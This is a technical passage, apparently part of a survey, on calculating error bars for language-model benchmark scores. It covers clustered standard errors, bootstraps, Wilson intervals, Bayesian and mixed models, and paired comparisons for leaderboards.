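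A test run can also link the answers to unrelated questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small open models answer the same questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that were right or wrong in the same runs. No such groups appeared in 12 experiments where every answer had its own random seed. They did appear in one experiment where all the questions in a run shared a seed, and in two where they shared worked examples in the prompt. Ali's method would often miss a small group, such as nine linked questions, so the 12 experiments without groups rule out only widespread links.

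When questions share a random seed, the model uses the same random numbers for each one, so a draw that favors answer B favors it on many questions. This may barely change the total score, because it raises the score on questions where B is correct and lowers it on the others. Shared worked examples are a bigger concern. Putting the same five examples before every question in effect makes the whole test one cluster, and the evaluator cannot tell from that run's item scores how much different examples would have changed the result.

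The same arithmetic applies when researchers average over models instead of questions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested how often 25 judge models change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. Seven of the judges came from one company, and models from the same company often share training data and methods. Standard errors clustered by company were 1.37 to 1.63 times as large as those that treated all the judges as independent, which corresponds to coverage between 85% and 77% for intervals that assume independence.

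### When the formula fits for another reason

A design effect that correctly predicts the spread of scores does not prove that the items share sources. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems without source labels. Qiu sorted the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty level and treated the groups as clusters. In one design, each test contained all the problems from 12 groups. In the other, every test had the same mix of subjects and levels.

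With an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.40, the formula predicted that scores in the first design would have 3.14 times the standard deviation of those in the second. The measured ratio was 2.87. In the first design, the ordinary interval covered the true score only 58% of the time. The scores varied enough to look severely clustered because some tests contained more hard problems than others. When every test had the same mix of easy and hard problems, coverage was 99%.

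The intraclass correlation is a share of variance, so any grouping that separates easy problems from hard ones produces a positive value. Grouping MATH-500 problems by difficulty level alone gave a correlation of 0.26. Difficulty also explains at least part of the small correlation on SWE-bench Verified. When Qiu compared tasks of similar difficulty, the share of variance between repositories fell from 3.4% to 1.2%.

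*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same mistake in repeated judgments by one model. A judge that reliably accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones gives very consistent verdicts on each answer. If researchers pool the correct and wrong answers, this consistency looks like a large design effect, although it only shows that the judge is accurate. Calculating the design effect separately for correct and wrong answers avoids the mistake.

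Whether the error bar should include variation in the mix of problems depends on the score being estimated. If a math benchmark always has the same number of problems from each subject and level, and the target score assumes that same mix, the differences between these groups are not error. But a team needs the wider error bar if it tests a model on whichever dozen groups it has at hand and reports the result as the model's skill at competition math.

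## Which corrections for related questions restore coverage, and when do they fail?

When items share a passage, a template or a code repository, the accuracy of an error bar depends far more on the number of these clusters than on the number of items. The usual corrections therefore work well on tests with hundreds of passages but badly on tests with only a few.

To see how the corrections differ, suppose a reading test has four passages with three questions each, and a model answers 3, 3, 2 and 0 questions correctly on the four passages. Its score is 8 out of 12, or 66.7%, and the ordinary standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 12), or 13.6 points. The true score here is the model's average over all passages of this kind.

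### Clustered standard errors and resampling whole clusters

To compute the clustered standard error, an evaluator subtracts the overall score from each item's score and adds up these differences within each cluster. With S for the sum in one cluster, G for the number of clusters and n for the number of items,

SE = √(S₁² + S₂² + … + S_G²) / n.

At 66.7%, the model should get two questions right per passage, so each sum is the number of right answers minus two:

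| Passage | Right answers | S | S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6, and √6 / 12 is 0.204. The clustered SE is thus 20.4 points, 1.5 times the ordinary one.

Squaring a sum produces the square of each item's difference plus the products for every pair of items in the cluster. Miller writes the formula as the ordinary variance plus those products. If a model tends to get all of a passage's questions right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error bar grows. If the results within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary SE. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate the intraclass correlation or assume that it is the same in every cluster. But MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists,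 that the method assumes the clusters are independent of one another and the analyst knows which cluster each item belongs to.

The cluster bootstrap gives nearly the same result by simulation. The evaluator draws G clusters with replacement from the test, keeps every item in each drawn cluster, computes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. With four passages, only 4⁴ = 256 draws are possible, and the interval runs from 25% to 100%. When the clusters are the same size, the standard deviation of the redrawn scores equals the clustered SE, so the bootstrap has the same weaknesses.

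### Why both methods fail with few clusters

The clustered SE uses each passage's difference from the overall score on this test, because the true average is unknown. That score is calculated from the same passages, so it tends to lie closer to them than the true average does, and the differences come out too small. With G passages of equally many questions, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance, which is three quarters for four passages.

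The estimate is also unstable because it is computed from only G sums. If the passages in a test happen to have similar scores, the error bar is far too short. The factor of 1.96 doesn't account for this, because it is meant for a known SE.

Both problems have simple remedies. Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) removes the bias, and replacing 1.96 with a quantile of the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom allows for the instability. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) describes this t distribution as standard practice when clusters are few. If the clusters are equally large and their averages are normally distributed, theory gives the exact coverage with and without the remedies:

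| Clusters | Coverage, clustered SE × 1.96 | Coverage after multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) | t quantile needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94.2% | 94.4% | 2.01 |

The plain clustered SE is therefore good enough for DROP's 588 passages or MGSM's 250 problems. In the four-passage example, the corrected SE is 23.6 points and the t quantile is 3.18, so the interval runs from −8% to 142% and includes every possible accuracy.

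### When a few clusters dominate

When clusters differ greatly in size, their number is a poor guide to whether clustered standard errors are reliable. Suppose a benchmark draws half its tasks from one repository and the rest equally from 11 others, and all the variance lies between repositories. The large repository then accounts for 92% of the variance of the score, but because it also makes up half the score, its difference from the score is small. The clustered variance estimate averages only 38% of the true variance, even after the correction for having 12 clusters.

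MacKinnon and colleagues describe two estimators that handle this better. For a simple average, CR2 (they call it CV2) divides each cluster's S² by one minus that cluster's share of the items. The jackknife estimator, CV3, divides by the square of that difference and multiplies the total by (G − 1)/G. In the example with 12 repositories, the CR2 estimate averages 60% of the true variance and the CV3 estimate 102%. This fits the simulations they cite, in which CV3 usually gave the most reliable tests, though it was sometimes too cautious. When all clusters are the same size, both estimators match the simple factor G/(G − 1).

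A variance estimate that is correct on average is still not enough here, because it depends almost entirely on a single comparison of the large repository with the rest. It therefore has little more than one degree of freedom, not 11. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) addresses this by combining CR2 with degrees of freedom estimated from the data's structure, and recommends reporting them next to the SE. Readers can then see from a low number that the SE itself is imprecise.

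Economists' other main remedy is the restricted wild cluster bootstrap, which *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) credits to Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller (2008). For a benchmark score, the evaluator picks a candidate value for the true score and computes each cluster's sum S of deviations from that value. In the simplest version, the evaluator then flips a coin for each cluster to decide whether to reverse the sign of its sum. The evaluator uses the new sums to compute how many standard errors the simulated score lies from the candidate, and repeats this for many sets of coin flips. The evaluator rejects the candidate if the real score lies more standard errors from it than at least 95% of the simulated scores do. The interval contains all the candidates that are not rejected.

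With G clusters there are 2^G patterns of signs, and reversing all the signs leaves the distance unchanged. Four clusters have 16 patterns, so at least 2 in 16, or 12.5%, are as extreme as the real result, and this version can't reject any candidate at the 5% level. It needs at least six clusters to produce a 95% interval that excludes anything. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild bootstrap as one of the methods to use in most cases, and report that in regressions it typically performs better than resampling whole clusters. But *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* notes that it too tends to perform worse with few clusters and remains sensitive to differences between them.

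### Measured coverage on benchmark data

Qiu tested the cluster bootstrap on the GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench designs that spread a fixed number of problems over fewer and fewer sources. On GSM-Symbolic, resampling whole templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary interval had covered the true score only 51% of the time, so the bootstrap restored most of the lost coverage, but not all of it.

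The remaining shortfall with 10 templates is about what theory predicts if the bootstrap resampled templates separately within each difficulty level. Each test then had four templates at one level and three at each of the other two. Resampling groups this small captures only about 70% of the variance, which, with seven degrees of freedom, gives an expected coverage of 85%. The 97% coverage with 50 templates is probably too favorable, because those tests used a fifth of the available templates.

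On SWE-bench Verified, coverage fell much further. Resampling whole repositories gave 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

With a single repository, every redrawn test is identical to the original and the interval has zero width. With two, a redrawn test contains the first repository twice, the second twice, or one of each. The interval therefore runs from the lower repository score to the higher one. It contains the true score only if one repository's score is above it and the other's is below, which happens about half the time.

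### Estimating the design effect from earlier results

A test that draws on one or two repositories contains almost no information about how repositories differ, but other evaluations may supply it. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation ρ from separate data and multiplied the ordinary error bar by the square root of the design effect:

half-width = 1.96 × ordinary SE × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of items per cluster. For GSM-Symbolic, the separate data were the same model's answers to problems based on 15 other original questions. With ten templates, the ordinary SE of about 3.4 points became 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 points by which scores actually varied.

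For single attempts, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic tests with several problems per template. On SWE-bench, where the separate data were ten other systems' public results on the same tasks, coverage was 94% to 95%, even for tests from a single repository. The source bootstrap never covered the true score in those single-repository tests.

The correction failed for pass@16. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu varied the size of the pilot (the separate data used to estimate ρ) and found that more questions helped, but not enough. These are the results for tests with ten templates:

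| Original questions in the pilot | Coverage, single attempts | Coverage, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 61% |
| 9 | 91% | 75% |
| 15 | 93% | 76% |
| 24 | 93% | 82% |

One difficulty is that 16 attempts at a problem give only one pass or fail for pass@16, so evaluators can't use the pilot to separate luck in the attempts from real differences between variants of a template. With 15 questions, the estimate of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot, and an estimate of zero leaves the error bar unchanged. Qiu advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

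Borrowing a value of ρ is also risky for single attempts, because ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. For the middle 90% of the 129 SWE-bench systems, it ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073. Suppose an evaluator uses the typical pilot value of 0.037 for a test with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. By the rule for bars of the wrong length, coverage would be about 90% for a system whose true ρ is 0.073 and 98% for one whose true ρ is 0.007. Qiu's average coverage of 94% to 95% can therefore include systems whose error bars miss the true score too often.

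A pilot needs no new model calls when earlier results are public. Otherwise it may need more calls than the evaluation itself. Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one 100-problem test. A pilot that large makes sense for a team that tests many versions of a model and can reuse the estimate of ρ, as long as ρ stays similar across versions.

### A Wilson interval for clustered questions

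Bowyer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no frequentist method tailored to clustered data is readily available for small tests. Survey statisticians have had one for decades. As Anglin explains, Korn and Graubard proposed in 1998 to put an effective sample size into an interval for proportions, and Dean and Pagano (2015) recommended a slightly different adjustment for few clusters. The evaluator estimates ρ from the test itself and computes

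n* = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) × (1.96 / t)²,

where t is the quantile with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The Wilson formula then uses n* in place of n. In the four-passage example, an analysis of variance gives ρ = 0.70, so the design effect is 2.4 and the 12 items count as 5. The t quantile of 3.18 reduces this to 1.9. The resulting interval runs from 15% to 96%, which is very wide but, unlike the t interval, stays between 0% and 100%.

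Anglin tested this in the simulation of classifiers applied to several texts per person, where the true accuracy was 90% and ρ was about 0.11. Each sample had between 5 and 50 people. The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals had roughly 95% coverage across these sizes when they used n*. The standard interval remained too short even with an adjustment for ρ. These are the results for 20 people with about 30 texts each:

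| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size only | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and t quantile | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an invented person | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with an invented person | 94.7% |

The invented person added to the data has one right and one wrong answer. Without this addition, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95% at about 30 texts per person, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

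The hierarchical bootstrap redraws people and then redraws texts within each person, which counts the variation between texts twice. Its coverage in this table is good because that error happens to cancel another. In Anglin's simulation, redrawing the texts adds about a fifth to the variance when each person has 30 texts, which offsets the shortfall from having only 20 people. With three texts per person it adds about half, and Anglin found those intervals too wide. On GSM-Symbolic, with ten variants per template and a ρ of 0.74, it would add only about 3%, too little to fix the template bootstrap. The adjusted Wilson interval is a safer choice because its correction for few clusters doesn't depend on errors canceling.

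So Bowyer and colleagues overstate the gap, at least for right-or-wrong scores. But Anglin's evidence covers only one accuracy and one value of ρ, and nobody seems to have compared the adjusted Wilson interval directly with Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. The adjusted Wilson interval also requires a value of ρ. If a model gets every item right, the scores don't vary, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from them and has to take a value from elsewhere.

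### The Beta-Binomial model

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). The target, θ, is the tested language model's overall accuracy. The cluster accuracies average θ and stay close to it when d is large. The number of right answers in a cluster then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, a binomial distribution whose success rate varies from cluster to cluster.

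The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior for d is exponential with mean 1. To compute an interval, the evaluator draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from these priors and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results. Resampling the θ values with these weights gives the posterior distribution, and its middle 95% is the credible interval. The method takes about a dozen lines of code and runs in at most a fifth of a second for the tests in the study.

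In the four-passage example, the credible interval runs from about 26% to 89%. These are the intervals from all the methods:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SE × 1.96 | 40% to 93% |
| Clustered SE × 1.96 | 27% to 107% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 25% to 100% |
| Corrected clustered SE with t quantile | −8% to 142% |
| Wilson, effective sample size only | 28% to 91% |
| Wilson, effective sample size and t quantile | 15% to 96% |
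| Beta-Binomial model | 26% to 89% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests with 3 to 100 items. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage on the small tests. Of the methods they tried, only the Beta-Binomial model was accurate at every size. This Bayesian model had an advantage, as in their simulations of independent questions, because the tests were drawn from its own priors. But its coverage stayed close to ideal when they changed the distribution of θ or fixed the accuracy.

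But even the tests with fixed accuracies used values of d drawn from the model's own prior, so they did not check what happens when the model is wrong about how strongly questions are related. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), and the prior gives a 63% chance that ρ is above 0.5. That suits GSM-Symbolic templates much better than SWE-bench repositories, where the median ρ was 0.034. Among 10,000 draws from the prior, the smallest ρ is typically about 0.09. For 12 repositories with 42 tasks each, assuming a ρ of 0.09 would make the interval about 1.4 times as wide as it should be, and most draws have a much higher ρ. An evaluator who expects weak clustering should choose a prior that gives more weight to larger values of d.

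### Hierarchical and mixed models

More general statistical models can handle several layers of grouping at once. A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, usually puts the chance of a right answer on the logit scale and treats it as a sum:

logit(P(right)) = ability of the model + effect of the passage + effect of the question.

The passage and question effects are random draws from normal distributions whose spreads the software estimates. NIST found that GLMMs gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy, with narrower intervals than simple averages did. This gain requires that the effects roughly follow the assumed distribution and that the formula include every important grouping. A GLMM with an effect for each question but none for each passage treats questions about the same passage as independent, as the ordinary SE does. NIST points out that there are some ways to check a GLMM's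 assumptions, and that its estimates of question difficulty can reveal faulty items.

In the talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* (2025), statistical software developers Kuhn and Couch call Miller's approach "very myopic" because such models already handle almost any evaluation design. They fitted one to 25 programming questions that three language models each answered three times. The frequentist and Bayesian versions gave almost identical results. Their intervals for the difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1 on the logit scale were −0.09 to 1.18 and −0.09 to 1.20, respectively.

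Their slides label the frequentist interval as 95%, but the p-value next to it is 0.156, which implies an SE of about 0.39. The interval extends only 1.64 of these SEs to each side, so it is a 90% interval.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's package for Bayesian models of this kind and recommend it for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Its models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate toward the average of all groups, especially when the group has little data.

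In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domain scores, so its target is an average over domains rather than over items. An evaluator could estimate the same target by averaging the two scores. The uncertainty of the overall estimate is harder to determine, because two domains provide very little information about how much domains vary, so it depends heavily on the prior.

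Luettgau and colleagues also warn that conventional error bars in this example are much narrower than their Bayesian intervals, but the bars they compare span one standard error, while their own intervals are 95% intervals. The usual 95% interval for the coding score would be 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%. For reasoning, both methods give 83% to 85%. Their examples use real evaluations with unknown true scores, so the examples can't show whether the intervals have the right coverage.

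### When nobody knows the clusters

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, propose finding the clusters automatically by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouping prompts with similar embeddings. They use a Bayesian model, treating the number of clusters as unknown and assuming that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. The overall score gives every cluster equal weight. On four sets of adversarial prompts, they estimate that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

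The method predicted held-out results with errors 4% to 73% smaller than those of models without clusters. Better prediction doesn't establish good coverage, though, and several of the intervals look too short. On prompts containing terminal control codes, the ordinary interval for Mamba-2.8B was 22% to 40%, while the new method gave 24% to 28%. If the prompts carried less information than they seemed to, the new interval should have been wider. It is narrower because the method accounts only for the uncertainty in each cluster's success rate, not the variation from drawing these clusters instead of others. The new interval therefore suits the fixed-items target, reweighted by cluster.

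The interval also depends on the choice of embedding. For Pythia-2.8B on prompts that ask a model to repeat a word, one embedding gave an interval of 64% to 69% and another gave 70% to 76%. The two intervals do not overlap, so at least one must miss the target. Automatic clustering may help find near-copies in a test, but Llewellyn and colleagues have not shown that it produces reliable error bars.

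### When clustering is the wrong correction

All of these corrections can make an error bar too wide if the clusters in the test are the only ones that matter. Abadie, Athey, Imbens and Wooldridge made the general argument in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2023), which Miller cites for the method. For an average score, whether to cluster depends on how the items were sampled, so correlated results within clusters are not a sufficient reason to do it.

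A formula from survey statistics, which Qiu uses in a more detailed form, makes this precise. Suppose a test includes G of the T clusters that the target covers, with m items drawn from each. If B is the variance between cluster averages and W is the variance within clusters, then, for equally large clusters with many items in each,

Var(score) = (1 − G/T) × B/G + W/(G × m).

The first term is the error from having only some of the clusters. The term has its full size when T is very large, and the clustered SE is then right. It disappears when the test includes every cluster, because G equals T. The usual clustered SE doesn't include this adjustment. Qiu found that ignoring the limited number of sources and problems caused errors of 13% to 35% in predictions of how much concentration increases the spread of scores.

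If a SWE-bench Verified score is meant to describe only the benchmark's own 12 repositories, multiplying its error bar by the square root of the 2.4 design effect would make the bar about 1.5 times as long as necessary and raise its coverage above 99%. An evaluator who used the longer bar would need more than twice as many tasks to reach a given precision.

A benchmark can need clustering for one grouping but not for another. In MGSM, the 250 math problems are a sample of the many that could have been used, so clustering by problem makes sense. But if the target is the average over MGSM's ten languages, those languages are not a sample, and clustering by language would wrongly count the differences between them as sampling error.

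Clustering is also wrong when evaluators draw items one at a time from the whole population. Qiu's tests of 40 random SWE-bench tasks drew them this way, and the ordinary interval was already accurate. The clustered standard error includes pairs of tasks from the same repository, whose results tend to agree, but omits pairs from different repositories, whose results differ slightly more than average and cancel out that agreement.

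The choice of method therefore starts with the target and then depends on the number of clusters. The boundaries in this table are approximate, because unequal clusters can make a large number behave like a small one:

| Clusters in the test | Recommended method | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All the clusters that the target covers | Ordinary interval, or an SE computed within each cluster | Too narrow for new passages, templates or repositories |
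| 50 or more, of similar size | Clustered SE or cluster bootstrap | Too narrow if a few clusters dominate or the score is near 0% or 100% |
| 10 to 49 | Wilson interval with effective sample size and t quantile; for other scores, CR2 or jackknife SE with a t quantile | Anglin tested the Wilson version at only one accuracy and one ρ; a perfect score gives no estimate of ρ |
| 5 to 9 | The same Wilson interval, or the Beta-Binomial model | Very wide intervals; the Bayesian result depends on the prior for ρ |
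| 1 to 4 | Ordinary interval widened by a design effect from earlier results | Needs comparable data from other sources or systems; coverage of only 76% to 85% for pass@16 on concentrated tests |
| Unknown | Search for near-copies and label the sources, then choose from the rows above | Similar wording doesn't always mean related results, and some clusters will remain hidden |

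## Are error bars on differences and rankings between models more reliable?

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which of two models is better, and separate error bars are a poor way to tell. Suppose the models take different tests of the same kind, so that their errors are independent, and each score has a standard error (SE) of s. The SE of the difference is then √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. AI companies mostly draw one-SE bars, which don't overlap when the scores are more than 2s apart. A reader who picks a winner whenever the bars don't overlap would do so in about 16% of comparisons between equally good models, because chance alone produces a gap that large that often.

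Bars of 1.96 SE err in the other direction. They separate only when the scores are more than 3.92 SE apart, which happens in 0.6% of ties. Bars that don't overlap are therefore strong evidence of a difference, but many pairs with overlapping bars would still differ significantly in an ordinary 5% test. To match that test, each bar would have to extend 1.39 SE on each side, making it an 83% interval.

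Even those bars would mislead on most benchmarks, because the models usually answer the same items and their errors are not independent.

### Comparing two models item by item

On a shared test, evaluators can compute the difference D = A − B between the two models' scores on each item and treat these differences like any other item scores. The SE of the overall difference is then

SE = √(Var(D) / n), with Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B).

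The covariance between two models' scores is positive when they tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The shared item difficulty then cancels in the difference, which shortens the error bar. If both scores have standard error s and the models' item scores have correlation ρ, the paired standard error of the difference is s × √(2 × (1 − ρ)).

For right-or-wrong answers, D is 1 on items that only A solves, −1 on items that only B solves, and 0 on the rest. With b and c for the shares of items that only A and only B solve,

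Var(D) = b + c − (b − c)².

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 380. They solve 360 of the same items, A alone solves 40, and B alone solves 20. Then Var(D) is 0.12 − 0.0016 = 0.1184, the paired SE is 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for A's 4-point lead runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points. An evaluator who knew only the two scores would have to use the independent formula, which gives an SE of 2.6 points and an interval from −1.1 to 9.1. The separate 95% error bars, 76.5% to 83.5% for A and 72.3% to 79.7% for B, also overlap, even though A is fairly clearly ahead.

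The correlation in this example is 0.66, and the independent interval is 1.7 times as long as necessary. It would cover the true difference about 99.9% of the time, so it rarely gives a false result but misses many real differences. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between open models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. For the median comparison, the independent formula required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

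A paired test can also end up too small if it is planned with software for independent samples. Kotawala gives the example of two models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, where detecting the gap 80% of the time takes 1,028 items. Three common calculators report a number of items per model that reflects the variance of only one model. A user who multiplies that number by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gets 515 items, which would detect the gap only about half the time.

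### What Wang found across many pairs of models

Pairing cancels shared difficulty but not answer noise, because each model's luck on an item is its own. To find out how much of each remains, Wang computed the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. On most of them it was close to the ordinary SE of one of the two models:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A).

For independent scores, the standard error of the difference would be 1.41 times SE(A), so the rule corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Under the rule, two models differ significantly when their scores are about two single-model SEs apart. One-SE bars stop overlapping at that same distance, so on shared items, checking whether they overlap is roughly a 5% test.

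Wang explains the rule with a simple statistical model. Suppose two language models with average accuracy p have the same chance u of solving any given item, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across items. The variance of u is p(1 − p)/2, half the variance of a single answer. The other half is answer noise. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the variance between items but adds the two models' answer noise together, giving 2 × p(1 − p)/2 = p(1 − p), the same as the variance of a single answer.

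Real pairs of models are not quite so alike, but Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds the remaining item variance in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the choice of items typically contributed less than half as much to the SE as answer noise did. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it contributed about one sixth as much. Averaging 36 answers per task would then cut the SE of the difference to roughly a quarter of its value with one answer per task. Averaging repeated answers often reduces the SE of a single model's score much less.

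Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | SE of the difference (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent formula, one answer per item | 6 | 11 |
| Independent formula, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

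Neither step alone shrinks the smallest detectable difference much, but together they cut it to about a quarter. The last column gives the smallest observed gap that is significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is exactly that large, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time, and the test will miss the difference. For the test to detect a difference 80% of the time, the true gap must be 2.8 SEs, or about 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

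The rule has exceptions. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can reason about short programs, item variance exceeded answer noise at a temperature of 0.2, so averaging would help less. Models close to guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU behave more like independent guessers, with a longer error bar. Wang studied only benchmarks that score correctness and did not adjust for clusters.

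For closely related models, the rule errs in the other direction and makes the bar too long. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro in Kotawala's data, the correlation between neighbors in the ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. At 0.99, the paired SE is 0.14 times one model's own SE, so the rule would give a bar seven times too long. No single bar per model can be right for comparisons with every other model, so a leaderboard has to publish item-level results or an SE for each pair to make accurate comparisons possible.

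Averaging also means that the evaluator is estimating the expected score of a single answer. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average score, 50% to 10%. But if users can check answers and try many times, A eventually solves every question, while B still solves only half. Those users could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on the average, even if its error bar is accurate.

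### Coverage on small tests

With a few hundred independent items, paired intervals cover the true difference about as often as they should. Kotawala simulated pairs of equally accurate models on 500 items and applied five standard paired tests, including the paired bootstrap. In every setting, each test had a false positive rate between 3.9% and 6.1%, against a target of 5%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated comparisons on 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. For models tested on separate items, they drew both accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and the normal-approximation interval for the difference had coverage "far below the target level" on small tests. That is an average, and coverage again varies widely with the models' true accuracies. If two models both have a true accuracy of 95% and each answers 30 separate items, the interval for their difference has 97.2% coverage, calculated from the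 binomial distribution, although the standard interval for either score alone has only 78.2%. When both models answer every item correctly, the interval for the difference has zero width but still covers the true difference, which is also zero. If the true accuracies are instead 95% and 85%, coverage is about 93%.

Pairing can make the small-test problem worse, because only the items the models disagree on provide information about the difference. In the extreme case, model A solves every item that model B solves, plus another 10% of the items. The observed difference is then the share of items that only A solves, so the paired interval behaves like the standard interval for a score of 10%. Its coverage is 80.9% with 30 items and 93.2% with 100.

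The normal approximation also produces false winners too often when two models disagree on only a few items. If model A alone solves four items and model B alone solves none, the 95% paired interval excludes zero, however many items the benchmark has. But when two equally good models disagree on four items, all four favor the same model one time in eight. An exact test, which calculates how often fair coin flips would be at least this lopsided, needs at least six disagreements to find a difference at the 5% level.

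In the paired simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, only Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage on small tests. Their paired Bayesian method gives each model a hidden, normally distributed score on each item and counts the item as solved if the score is above zero. A positive correlation between the models' hidden scores makes them more likely to solve the same items. Each model's accuracy has a uniform prior, and the prior for the correlation favors positive values. The method draws 10,000 combinations of accuracies and correlation from these priors and weights each by how well it fits the results.

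The simulated data came from the same priors that the Bayesian interval uses, which favored that interval. In further simulations, Bowyer and colleagues fixed the models' accuracies at gaps of 0, 3 and 8 points. The ordinary paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the gap was 0, and worse at the other two gaps. These simulations did not change the distribution of the correlation. The prior assigns only about a 2% chance to a hidden correlation above 0.9, so the Bayesian interval is probably too wide when comparing two near-copies of the same model on a small test.

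They also consider it reasonable to draw each model's accuracy from its own Beta posterior and subtract. This simpler method needs only the two scores, but its intervals are usually wider because it ignores the pairing.

### Does clustering matter for differences?

A passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so its effect cancels in the difference. Clusters therefore matter only where one model has a particular advantage, and the relevant intraclass correlation is the one between item differences in the same cluster. Kotawala estimated this correlation for the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the MMLU-Pro top ten, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters, and found a median of only 0.001.

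But the 12,032 items average 859 per subject, so the median design effect is still 1.88. By the rule for bars that are too short, the ordinary paired interval would cover the true difference 85% of the time. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, whose gap comes mainly from a few subjects, the design effect is 31.5 and coverage would be 27%.

Kotawala calls a gap "unresolved" if it is smaller than 2.8 SEs, meaning that a benchmark of this size would detect such a gap less than 80% of the time. Without clustering, four of the nine gaps are unresolved. With clustering, six are. This is a stricter standard than an ordinary 5% test, which requires 1.96 SEs, as these conversions of Kotawala's results show:

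| Ranks compared | Gap (points) | Design effect | Gap in ordinary paired SEs | Gap in clustered SEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 7.5 | 6.37 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 1.7 | 1.52 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 2.63 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 6.74 | 4.0 | 1.56 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 2.7 | 1.96 |

The largest gap in the table, between ranks 4 and 5, becomes unresolved but stays significant. The gap between ranks 5 and 6 goes from clearly significant to not significant, and the gap between ranks 8 and 9 is almost exactly at the threshold.

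The clustered standard errors are imprecise because there are only 14 clusters, of unequal size. Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times, and five or six of the nine pairs were unresolved in 99.9% of the draws. Leaving out one subject at a time also gave five or six. Grouping the items by difficulty instead of subject left all nine unresolved, but that grouping has the same flaw as Qiu's difficulty groups on MATH-500.

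Whether to count the subjects as sampled clusters depends on what the comparison is meant to estimate. MMLU-Pro's designers chose 14 subjects, and every model is tested on all of them. If the question is which model does better on new items from those subjects, differences between subjects are not sampling error, and four is the right count of unresolved pairs. Messing likewise treats MMLU's subjects as fixed.

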